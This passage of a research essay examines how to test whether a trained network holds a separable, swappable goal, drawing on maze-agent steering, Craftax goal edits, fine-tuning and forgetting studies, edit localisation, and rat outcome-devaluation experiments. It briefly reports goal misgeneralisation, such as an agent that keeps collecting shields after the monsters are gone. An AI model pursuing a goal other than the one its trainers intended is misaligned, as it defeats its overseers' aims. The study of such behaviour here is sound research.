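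A strict version of Definition 2 would therefore fail some systems that do have separable goals. If someone changed which final positions count as good in a chess program and left its search untouched, the program would play worse for the new goal than it did for the old one. The natural fix is to require only that the general skills survive. For a program with readable code, a tester can remove the endgame table and the rules for winning, measure how well the bare search does, then change the goal and measure it again. In a trained network, nobody has labelled which skills are general. To find out, the tester has to see which skills help with other goals, and that requires already being able to give the network other goals.

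### Testing in mazes left out of the retraining

Even if the retrained mouse does as well as it did before, the retraining may have taught it the skill again. The tester can check for this with held-out situations, which were not used in the retraining. These situations should require something the network could only have learned in its original training.

Suppose two mouse networks, A and B, learn to reach the top right corner in thousands of mazes, many of which have a door that opens when the mouse steps on a plate. The two networks reach the corner equally often. A tester then sets aside 100 new mazes. Ten have only plain walls, and she uses these to retrain each network to go to the bottom left. The other 90 have a door in the way. She also trains a third network from scratch on the same ten mazes until it stops improving.

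| Network | Reached the top right before retraining | Reached the bottom left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| B | 84 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Trained from scratch | – | 9 of 90 |

Network A can't have learned about doors from ten mazes that had none. The network trained from scratch shows that the 90 mazes are too hard for a mouse to get through without knowing about doors. The tester can express the surviving skill as a share, much like the score of Everitt and colleagues but with the network trained from scratch in place of the random policy. This share is (81 − 9)/(84 − 9) = 0.96 for A and (12 − 9)/(84 − 9) = 0.04 for B.

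The table rewritten entry by entry would do badly here, because retraining on ten mazes leaves its entries for the other 90 unchanged. If someone used a route planner to fill in the table for all 100 mazes, the table would do well, but no mazes would be held out.

B's result has two possible explanations. B may have forgotten how to use doors, or it may have learned a goal, such as following the left-hand wall, that only looked like "reach the bottom left" in the ten retraining mazes. Shah and colleagues saw the second kind of failure in a simple game where an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't do this.

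The tester can separate the two explanations by watching what B does at doors. If B steps on the plates and gets through, it still has the skill and has only learned the wrong goal, like the agent that navigated well while following the wrong guide. She could then retrain B on more varied mazes, as long as they still have no doors.

She also has to avoid replay, a common remedy for forgetting in which people fine-tuning a large model mix in some of its original training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with data from the original model's training and with new answers that the unmodified model generated, partly chosen to preserve skills such as reasoning and following instructions. Replay makes sense when the aim is a useful model, but if she added a few hundred old mazes with doors to the ten retraining mazes, A's success would no longer show whether it had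 kept the skill or relearned it during retraining.

### How much fine-tuning makes networks forget

Whether skills survive also depends on the retraining method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for its own correct answers. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can.

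To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best combinations of new and old skill that each method achieved. They measured the language model's old skills with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. The robot's old skill was opening and closing drawers. With reinforcement learning, the old skills hardly declined as the new one improved. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their old skills, especially after training on mathematics.

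Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They took a small network that had learned to classify clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, and retrained it only on the digits. The best predictor of how much it forgot about clothes was the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the digit task. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 percent for the total change in the weights. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 percent. The researchers don't know why a larger divergence does more damage.

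They argue that reinforcement learning succeeds because it strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, and so finds a solution close to the model's old behaviour. When they used supervised training with labels designed to keep the divergence as low as possible, the small network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Skills may be harder to preserve in a goal swap than in the digit task, where any even digit was a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so the network could improve without changing its behaviour much. A mouse that has to go left where it used to go right must change its behaviour more. In the earlier example with five actions, reversing one confident decision took 6.3 bits of divergence. If forgetting rises with divergence in the same way for mice, swapping a goal could cause a greater loss of skill than learning chemistry does,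 whichever method the trainer uses.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) doubt that imitation causes the forgetting. They trained a model with seven billion weights to use software tools and compared two settings for supervised fine-tuning. The setting that made smaller changes at each step scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old skills. In another test, a well-chosen setting gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions and lost only 1.4 on the old skills.

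Supervised fine-tuning didn't always do this well. On legal questions from the American bar exam, it gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method that trains the model on its own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. That method wasn't ordinary reinforcement learning. Joshi and colleagues also found a case where supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews several other studies that favour training on a model's own answers, including one where reinforcement learning caused less forgetting over a sequence of tasks with text and images.

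Joshi and colleagues measured losses mostly on tests where the model had to write something, such as a program, while scores on tests with fixed answer options were fairly stable. They point out that the model might still have the knowledge but have trouble producing it, and they suggest testing the same skills with multiple-choice questions to find out. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, if a little tuning brings a skill back, the model had it all along.

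Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference inside a model with three billion weights. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that the model relied on for chemistry questions. Of these heads, 59.0 percent still mattered after supervised fine-tuning on such questions, and 72.5 percent after further reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old skills, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

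That result doesn't directly contradict the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Rojas Nunez and colleagues calculated the divergence on the old tasks, not the new one, and they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the original. The percentages are also less impressive than they look. Each set of important heads contained roughly half of the model's heads, so two unrelated sets would share about half of their heads by chance.

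Since the same network can keep its skills with one learning rate and lose them with another, the tester should try gentle settings before she concludes that a network's skills depend on its old goal. But if gentle training usually preserves the skills of large models, the condition may not exclude many of them. (The experiments don't settle this, because like the work on TinyLoRA they improved skills and didn't replace goals.)

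### Separate goals and shared features

Even if network A really did keep its skill with doors, it could have done so without a goal slot. The early layers of a network often detect things useful for many purposes, and the mouse's might detect walls, plates and doors. Its later layers might contain two habits, "if a door is in the way, step on the plate" and "otherwise, go up and right where you can". Retraining could leave the first habit alone and change the second to "go down and left where you can". In mazes simple enough for this to work, the mouse would pass every held-out test.

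The second habit determined where the mouse ended up, but it wasn't a goal slot, because it holds a direction rather than a destination. To send the mouse to a square in the middle of the maze, the trainer would have to replace that habit with different habits for different sides of the square. The retraining preserved a set of features and a way of dealing with doors, which would be just as useful to a mouse without any destination.

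To help separate these possibilities, the tester could train another network on the same pictures of mazes without letting it steer a mouse, for example by teaching it to report which doors are open. She then retrains it on the same ten mazes she used for A. If it reaches the bottom left in 75 of the 90 held-out mazes, shared features are enough to explain most of A's success. If it reaches it in only 15, A must have brought something more from its original training, though that could still be a habit of stepping on plates rather than a planner with a target.

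Evidence about a network's internal representations has the same limitation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how language models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning. They used a similarity score on which 1 means the paragraphs keep the same relations to each other. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning largely preserved the features, but a model can have the same features whether or not it stores a goal.

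The rotation trick is an even simpler way to pass Definition 2 without a goal slot, because it preserves the mouse's skill with doors and requires no retraining. The tester can again guard against it by drawing new targets at random. But a network that passes for all of them might still need different weights changed for each target.

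## Requiring that the change be made in one place

Anyone who gives a new target to a mouse with a target register writes to the same register every time. If a mouse has only habits, a trainer may have to change how it behaves in corridors for one target and how it behaves near doors for another. A defender of the swap test can use this difference and demand that one fixed place accept many goals:

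> Definition 3 (the same-site requirement). A network has a separable goal only if some small, fixed part of it can take many settings, each of which makes the network pursue a different goal while everything outside that part stays the same.

This is the earlier claim about one place for all goals, with "all" weakened to "many" and the place limited to a small part of the network.

### What counts as one place

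An edit can be local because it changes few weights, changes few activations, or stays inside one functional part. A functional part, such as a thermostat's dial, does one job and affects the rest of the system only through a known set of inputs and outputs.

An edit can be local in one of these ways and not in another. If a planner scores outcomes with a reward model that has a million weights, replacing that model changes all million weights but stays inside one functional part. Changing 500 weights scattered over every layer is local if one counts weights, but those weights may not share a function. Setting one activation changes no weights, and it lasts only for the current move, so someone has to repeat it at every step or build it into a bias.

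Wentworth's proposal needs a part defined by its function, because he wants to give a search process a new target. Experimenters often start with weights or activations, which they can count without first understanding the network.

### Swapping left and right

In a T-shaped maze, a mouse starts at the foot of the stem. The network steers it up the stem, right at the junction and along the crossbar to the top right corner. From anywhere in the left arm, the mouse would also go right. If we swap the last layer's weights for "left" and "right", the mouse still goes up the stem, but it turns left at the junction and ends up in the top left corner, pushing against the wall.

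If 256 neurons feed into the last layer, the swap affects 512 weights and two biases. It has the same effect as exchanging two activations, the scores for left and right, and it stays inside the output layer. So the edit is local whether one counts weights, activations or functional parts. But the output layer only turns features into scores for moves, and it contains no destination before or after the swap.

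The edit fails when the route to the top left corner starts with a right turn. Suppose someone bricks up the left arm one square past the junction and opens a passage from the right arm round to the top left corner. The edited mouse turns left into the dead end. The original network would have left the dead end by going right, so the edited one pushes left against the bricks forever. A planner targeting the top left corner would go right and take the passage.

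A symmetric maze doesn't guarantee success either. The open five-by-five grid is symmetric, but the mouse's old table has "right" in the first four columns and "up" only in the last. After the swap, a mouse that starts in the middle of the bottom row runs to the bottom left corner and gets stuck, because every entry in the first column is now "left".

The earlier trick of rotating the network works in every maze because it changes both the first and last layers. Requiring that the change be made in one place therefore rules out the rotation but still allows a cruder swap that often fails. Testing on held-out mazes would reveal those failures, and a long list of random targets would rule out both the swap and the rotation.

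A part of a network may not hold a goal even if changing that part alone lets the network perform many different tasks. Williams and colleagues got a random network to perform seven image tasks by training only its biases, but that network had no earlier skill to redirect. A tester still has to check that the network's old capabilities survive the change and that the network uses them for the new task.

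### Rotating a hidden layer

Whether a goal is stored in a single unit can depend on how someone writes the network down. Suppose a network controls a mouse in a straight corridor with squares numbered from 0 to 10. One hidden unit holds the target square *t*, which is the unit's bias, and another holds the mouse's square *m*. Neither unit has an activation function. The next layer computes *t* − *m*, and the mouse goes right if the result is positive and left if it is negative.

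Now replace the two units with

*u* = 0.6*t* − 0.8*m* and *v* = 0.8*t* + 0.6*m*.

This rotates the pair of numbers around the origin without changing its length, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The next layer can undo the rotation with different weights, because *t* − *m* = 1.4*u* + 0.2*v*.

| | Target 10, mouse at 5 | Target 0, mouse at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original units (*t*, *m*) | 10, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Rotated units (*u*, *v*) | 2, 11 | −4, 3 |
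| Result in both networks | 5 (go right) | −5 (go left) |

The two networks make the same move in every situation. Moving the target from 10 to 0 requires changing one bias in the original network and two in the rotated one, from 6 to 0 and from 8 to 0. Both of those units in the rotated network also depend on where the mouse is. In a layer of 1,000 units, a rotation could spread the target evenly over all of them, and each bias would then change only about 3 percent as much as the original one did.

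Language models contain layers like this. In an attention head, one matrix extracts values from the words and another writes the result back. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that any invertible change of coordinates between the two matrices leaves the output unchanged if the second matrix undoes it. Only the product of the two matrices affects what the model does, so we can't tell from its behaviour which coordinates are the real ones.

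Engineers sometimes rotate whole models on purpose. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, rotates the activations that pass between a model's blocks and cancels the rotation in the next block's weights. This works because the normalisation between blocks divides the activations by their length, which a rotation doesn't change. Another common kind of normalisation first subtracts the average. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction breaks the symmetry unless someone first rewrites the model in an equivalent form.

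An activation function on the units themselves can also make the rotated network behave differently from the original. If both units in the corridor network had ReLUs, the original values 0 and 5 would pass through unchanged, but the rotated value −4 would become 0. The result would be 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the mouse would go right instead of left. Individual units can therefore have a special status in some layers, but in others the choice of which unit holds the goal is arbitrary.

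### A maze network that tracks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal inside a trained network and tried to change it. To their knowledge, nobody had pinpointed a goal representation in a trained policy network before. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, and it steers a mouse through mazes, which it receives as small colour images. Other researchers had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always within the five-by-five region of squares at the top right.

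When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes fetched it and sometimes went towards the top right corner. Mini and colleagues predicted which it would do with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps between the cheese and the fork where the two routes part. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. They concluded that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the maze.

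About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that coarsely maps the maze. The researchers looked through them by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different location, and in 11 percent when it was in the same location.

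Another measurement gave a less clear result. Giving the 11 channels activations from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26 percent across all the squares of 30 mazes, compared with 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same location. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the first 11 channels respond to where the cheese is, but they also seem to carry something else that affects the mouse. Mini and colleagues called these numbers somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese.

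The most striking edit changed a single activation out of 32,768. The researchers set the activation at a point they chose on channel 55's grid to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how reliable this was, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this average was 0.647 per move for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for an edit to all 11. At those rates, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3 percent of the time with the first edit and 2.6 percent with the second. It can still arrive after a wrong move, and some squares were much easier to reach than others.

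Steering was harder in larger mazes and when the target was farther from the path to the top right corner. It still raised the average probability of reaching a square at every distance. But putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. They describe its goals as redundant, distributed and retargetable.

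Channel 55 comes fairly close to meeting the same-site requirement. It is one fixed place with 256 activations, and it can be set to many targets without retraining. But it controls only part of what the mouse pursues. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Whatever draws the mouse to that corner is at least partly outside the 11 channels.

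It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal. If a taxi driver is looking for the station and someone moves it on his map, he will drive to the wrong street, but his destination is still the station. Raising an activation in channel 55 may likewise change where the network registers cheese while leaving it in pursuit of cheese.

Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, which they called a cheese vector. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and they thought the subtraction probably removed the network's ability to see cheese at that spot. It also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse keener on cheese. Channel 55 is something like a slot for the goal if the goal is "go to this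 square", but if the goal is "get cheese", the edit looks more like a change to what the network perceives. A better test for a goal like "get cheese" would be to make the mouse seek a different kind of object, wherever that object was.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, then retrained copies of them to reach another. This gave 96 twice-trained agents. To test their preferences, the researchers put them in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object they reached first.

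After retraining, the agents still favoured objects that shared a shape or colour with the first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If retraining had overwritten a single goal slot, that preference should have disappeared. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. The order of training could also greatly affect their preferences. Scores fitted to some of the object pairs predicted the favoured object in 89.73 percent of the others, so the agents weren't choosing randomly.

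This suggests that the retraining added new preferences to the old ones. It doesn't rule out a goal slot, because Brown and Young studied what the agents did, and retraining could have worked around a slot. They could predict the agents' choices quite well with a model that has only a few hidden variables, but nobody has located those variables in the networks.

### The Craftax agent

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find and change goals in a richer game, and *Searching for Goals* reports the same work. The game, Craftax, is similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and try to stay alive. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights that takes in a record of its recent observations. It had trained for a billion steps, with rewards for completing increasingly complex achievements.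 The researchers hoped the game would encourage long-range reasoning that they could aim at different goals.

The study first looked for goals in the agent's activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to predict which of several candidate goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the observation before the agent had processed it. It is often obvious from the surroundings and the inventory what to do next. Steering the agent's activations along the probes' directions also failed to make it pursue other goals.

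The study concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals internally, but the probes only weakly support this. If the observation already shows what a sensible player would do next, a probe on the activations can hardly do better, even if the agent stores its current goal somewhere. A linear probe can also miss a goal that the network encodes in another way. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving around a grid non-linearly encoded a rough map that included the approximate location of its goal. The failed steering is better evidence, but it covers only the directions that the probes found.

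The other approach was to change the weights:

1. Fine-tune the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalise changes to the weights heavily.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent, and measure how well it does under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01 to 1 percent) from a fine-tuned agent into the original agent was enough to make the original kill cows, craft torches or build bridges across water as well as the fine-tuned agent did.

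These edits are local in the sense that they change few weights, but even 500 weights of 32 bits take up 16,000 bits, far more than it takes to name one reward from a short list. The study found no common set of weights that could point the agent at any goal; different sets seemed tied to particular goals. The study suggests that the agent has reflexes that become active under certain conditions, and that fine-tuning for coal, say, might only strengthen the reflexes that help it gather coal. Most of the new rewards were for things that already earned a reward the first time the agent did them in a normal game. So the method may only strengthen goals the agent has already picked up, and it's unclear how to use it to give the agent an arbitrary new one.

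On this evidence, the Craftax agent fails the same-site requirement. If behaving as a goal requires is enough to pursue that goal, the agent would pass the bare swap test, so the same-site requirement changes the result in this case.

Still, the result depends on the method used to look for a common place. Two rounds of fine-tuning with the same reward can change different weights, because many settings may produce the same behaviour. A small overlap between the weights changed for cows and those changed for coal means little unless repeated runs for cows overlap more with each other. The study had the right kind of control, because it compared the five runs for each reward with one another as well as comparing runs for different rewards.

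A tester could also create a single place that works for every goal by combining the separate sets of weights. Ten goals with 50,000 weights each involve at most 500,000 weights, a tenth of the network, and retraining only those weights can instill any of the ten goals. To prevent this, she should choose the place using some goals and test it with others. For example, she could find the weights that matter for cows, coal and torches, freeze all the rest, and try to retrain the agent to build bridges. She should then repeat the retraining with an equally large set of weights chosen at random. If the random set works just as well, the chosen place isn't special.

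### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Comparing with random places matters because an edit can work in a place that doesn't hold what it changes. The best evidence for this comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows where to change it. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights.

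To locate a fact, they use causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If it rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of what the noise removed, which suggests that they carry information about the fact.

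Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME to change facts, which it does by rewriting one weight matrix in a chosen layer. An edit might make the model output that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. At layer 6, ROME achieved an average of 99 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and it averaged over 96 percent at every other layer they tried except the last.

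The edits didn't work better where the tracing located the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. Since ROME succeeded almost everywhere, there wasn't much variation left to explain. But with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

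They suggested that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that later layers read, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributes. They found this puzzling too, because swapping whole layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They also warned that they had tested only short factual prompts in English on two fairly small models.

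Later work has defended localisation for editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the method of localisation matters. Tracing effects on the output tends to find the components that format a known fact as an answer, but fine-tuning the components where the model looks the fact up gave more robust edits. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) located facts in individual neurons. Its edits succeeded more often than those of other methods that locate a fact before editing it, carried over better to related questions, and changed other facts less, though the model's writing became somewhat less fluent.

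Both papers show that knowing where something is can help people edit it. A swap test relies on the opposite inference, from the success of an edit to the location of a goal. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give a strong reason to distrust that inference. They tried to make a language model with seven billion weights and 1,024 attention heads answer questions truthfully. They used linear probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Pushing the activations of these heads in the direction of truth made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well.

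Wang and Veitch's next experiments weaken the evidence that truthfulness is located in those 16 heads. They used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also sampled 24 single heads at random. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had stood out in the probing. The original 16 heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes itself.

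Facts and truthfulness aren't goals like the mouse's, so these experiments don't show where goals are. But they do show that a tester can't infer a goal's location from the fact that an edit there redirects the network. Inferring it from the output swap in the T-shaped maze would be a simple case of the same mistake. Successful edits in several places wouldn't show that the mouse has no target register either, since even a mouse with one goes the wrong way if someone tampers with its outputs.

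Part of the trouble is that a trained edit can itself produce much of the new behavior. In the single-head experiment, each edit had about 4,200 trained numbers. A register for one of 1,024 cells holds only ten bits. If ten bits in one place can send the mouse to any cell in unfamiliar mazes, and ten bits elsewhere can't, that is good evidence that the first place holds a target.

### Whether a goal can be spread out and still separable

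A dispute about beliefs and desires raised a similar question decades ago. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs, desires and the like are functionally discrete states that have a meaning and cause things. Ramsey, Stich and Garon attributed this claim to common sense in 1990. They argued, in Stich's later summary, that certain connectionist models of belief are incompatible with the common-sense view. (Connectionist models are neural networks offered as theories of the mind.)

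But a state can be functionally discrete without having its own units. In the rotated corridor network, subtracting 6 from one bias and 8 from the other moves the target from square 10 to square 0 and leaves the network's information about the mouse's position unchanged. Subtracting half as much moves the target to square 5. The goal occupies one direction in the space of activations, and someone who knows the direction can set any target by choosing a single number.

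A goal stored in several copies can also meet this requirement. Flint's tree carries its specification in every cell, and the maze network tracked the cheese in at least 11 channels. If one instruction can write the same new target into every copy, it is reasonable to count the copies as one place. The Craftax agent seems to be different, because nobody has found an instruction that covers both cows and coal.

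So a spread-out goal can be separable, but the tester needs a description of the network that puts the goal in one place. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) discusses a network trained on a small logical task about whether things are equal. Inspecting its weights doesn't reveal whether it carries out a certain step-by-step algorithm. But researchers learned a reversible translation of its activations, after which separate parts of the translated network corresponded to the algorithm's variables. A mouse's target could be hidden in its network in the same way.

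But the same-site requirement becomes trivial too unless the choice of translation is limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different activations. A tester could therefore redescribe a network as a planner with a target register even if the network had memorised the right move for every situation.

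Their experiments show that this problem arises in practice. The task was to work out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They gave language models random weights, so that the models couldn't do the task, and then trained flexible translations of their activations. To check a translation, they replaced the value of one supposed variable with its value from another sentence, much as Mini and colleagues copied activations between mazes. The output changed as the algorithm predicted 100 percent of the time.

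Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, avoids this result. The tester could still find the target in the rotated corridor network, but she would miss any goal that a network encodes non-linearly, as the language model on the grid seems to do. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be. But they found that simpler translations were enough as a model's training progressed, so a tester could at least report how complicated a translation she needed and compare it with what a random network needs. She usually finds a translation by training it, and a flexible enough translation can learn the algorithm itself, even when the network hasn't.

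## Forbidding new learning during the test

After retraining a network on a new goal, a tester has to work out how much of the new behaviour came from the retraining. She can avoid this problem by not training on the new goal at all:

> Definition 4 (the swap test without new learning). A system that pursues a goal *G* has a separable goal if some edit makes it pursue a different goal *G*′ at once, before any practice at *G*′, and nobody used training on *G*′ to find the edit.

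Under this definition, a network that must be trained further before it heads for the new corner is like the beginner who can learn French but doesn't speak it. The last clause rules out training a copy of the network and transferring the changed weights. The weights that made the Craftax agent kill cows came from such a copy, so that edit doesn't count. The edit to channel 55 in the maze network does count, because the researchers set the activation by hand.

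### A lever and a food that makes rats ill

Animal psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever seems to press in order to get the food, but the rewards may only have given it a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Retraining can't show which is true, because the rat will eventually stop pressing either way if the lever starts to deliver something unpleasant.

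Outcome devaluation gets around this in three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats the pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several repetitions it eats far fewer of them.
3. The experimenter puts the rat back with the lever and counts how often it presses. The lever now delivers nothing.

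The rat has never received a food it dislikes from pressing the lever. If pressing is a habit, the illness should not affect it. If the rat presses because it expects pellets and wants them, it should press less from the start, by combining two things it learned separately. Any rat presses less once a lever stops delivering food, so the experimenter also needs a control group.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave rats one food for pressing a lever and a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made one group averse to the food from the lever and the other averse to the second food. In both experiments, the first group pressed less. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and later tests showed that their aversions were about equally strong.

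An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why the third step has to take place without food. Rats that had become averse to sugar pellets pressed the levers as much as healthy rats when the levers delivered nothing, but less than healthy rats when the levers delivered pellets again. If the researchers had run only the second test, they could have mistaken a habit for the pursuit of a goal, and someone who retrains a network can make the same mistake.

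### The belief and desire criteria

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by what it believes and wants. The action must depend on the animal's belief that the action brings about a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on the animal's desire for that outcome (the desire criterion).

Outcome devaluation changes the desire, but an experimenter can test the belief by changing whether the action still produces the outcome. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three such experiments, in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. People who had practised for three days cut back their pressing just as much as people with less practice. A rat can learn of such a change only through experience, so a test of its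 beliefs has to allow some new learning.

The swap test corresponds to the desire criterion, because moving the mouse's target changes what the mouse is after. Bricking up a passage instead affects where its moves lead. A network could adjust to a moved target without being able to adjust to a blocked passage.

Even outcome devaluation forbids only new learning about the lever, since the rat learns in the second step that the pellets make it ill. Rats sometimes need to learn about the food before a change in what they want can affect their behavior. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then made them less hungry. In a test without food, the reduced hunger had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets when they weren't hungry. Definition 4 should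 therefore allow a system to learn what the new goal is worth, provided that this doesn't also teach it how to reach the goal.

### Whether long practice turns a goal into a habit

Adams reported in 1982 that extended training could make pressing insensitive to devaluation. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after the food was paired with illness, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as their controls. If this is right, two rats can behave identically in training and differ in the test because one has practised longer. A network might change in the same way, so the test should be run on the final network, not an earlier version.

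Dickinson argued in 1985 that an overtrained animal presses at such a steady rate that it no longer experiences getting more by pressing more, and that this matters rather than the amount of training. The reward schedule can have a similar effect. If a lever gives a reward for every tenth press on average, pressing twice as fast brings twice as many rewards. If it gives a reward for the first press after about a minute, pressing faster brings hardly any more. Time-based schedules are typically better at producing habits, according to *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*.

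Later experiments on rats have given mixed results:

- Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, used levers that paid by the number of presses. The rats' sensitivity to devaluation seemed to grow with training.
- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol and still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions.
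- Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, used a lever that paid by time. The rats responded to devaluation after 16 days of this training, but not after two or eight days, and not after another 15 days.

Iguchi's rats failed the test at the beginning too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that animals start with a goal and gradually form a habit.

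The effect is even harder to find in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had practised for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments, two of them using Tricomi's task, in which longer training failed to produce habits.

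In one of the other studies, 74 students learned to press a pedal when a signal warned of an electric shock to one wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. They also secretly switched off the other shocks, so that nobody could learn from the results. Longer practice didn't make students more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected wrist.

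Two other teams also found no effect of longer training on Tricomi's task. Because most people in both groups hardly adjusted their pressing, the teams concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version of the task with money, in which one of two rewards turned into a loss.

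Of their 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their pressing, and most of the other 36 changed it somewhat. Longer practice didn't make people less sensitive and, if anything, made them more so. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people with three days of practice, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. People who pressed as if by habit tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant, with a moderate correlation of 0.32. The data from the two earlier teams showed a weaker correlation in the same direction. Some of the people who pressed as if by habit had also misunderstood the instructions.

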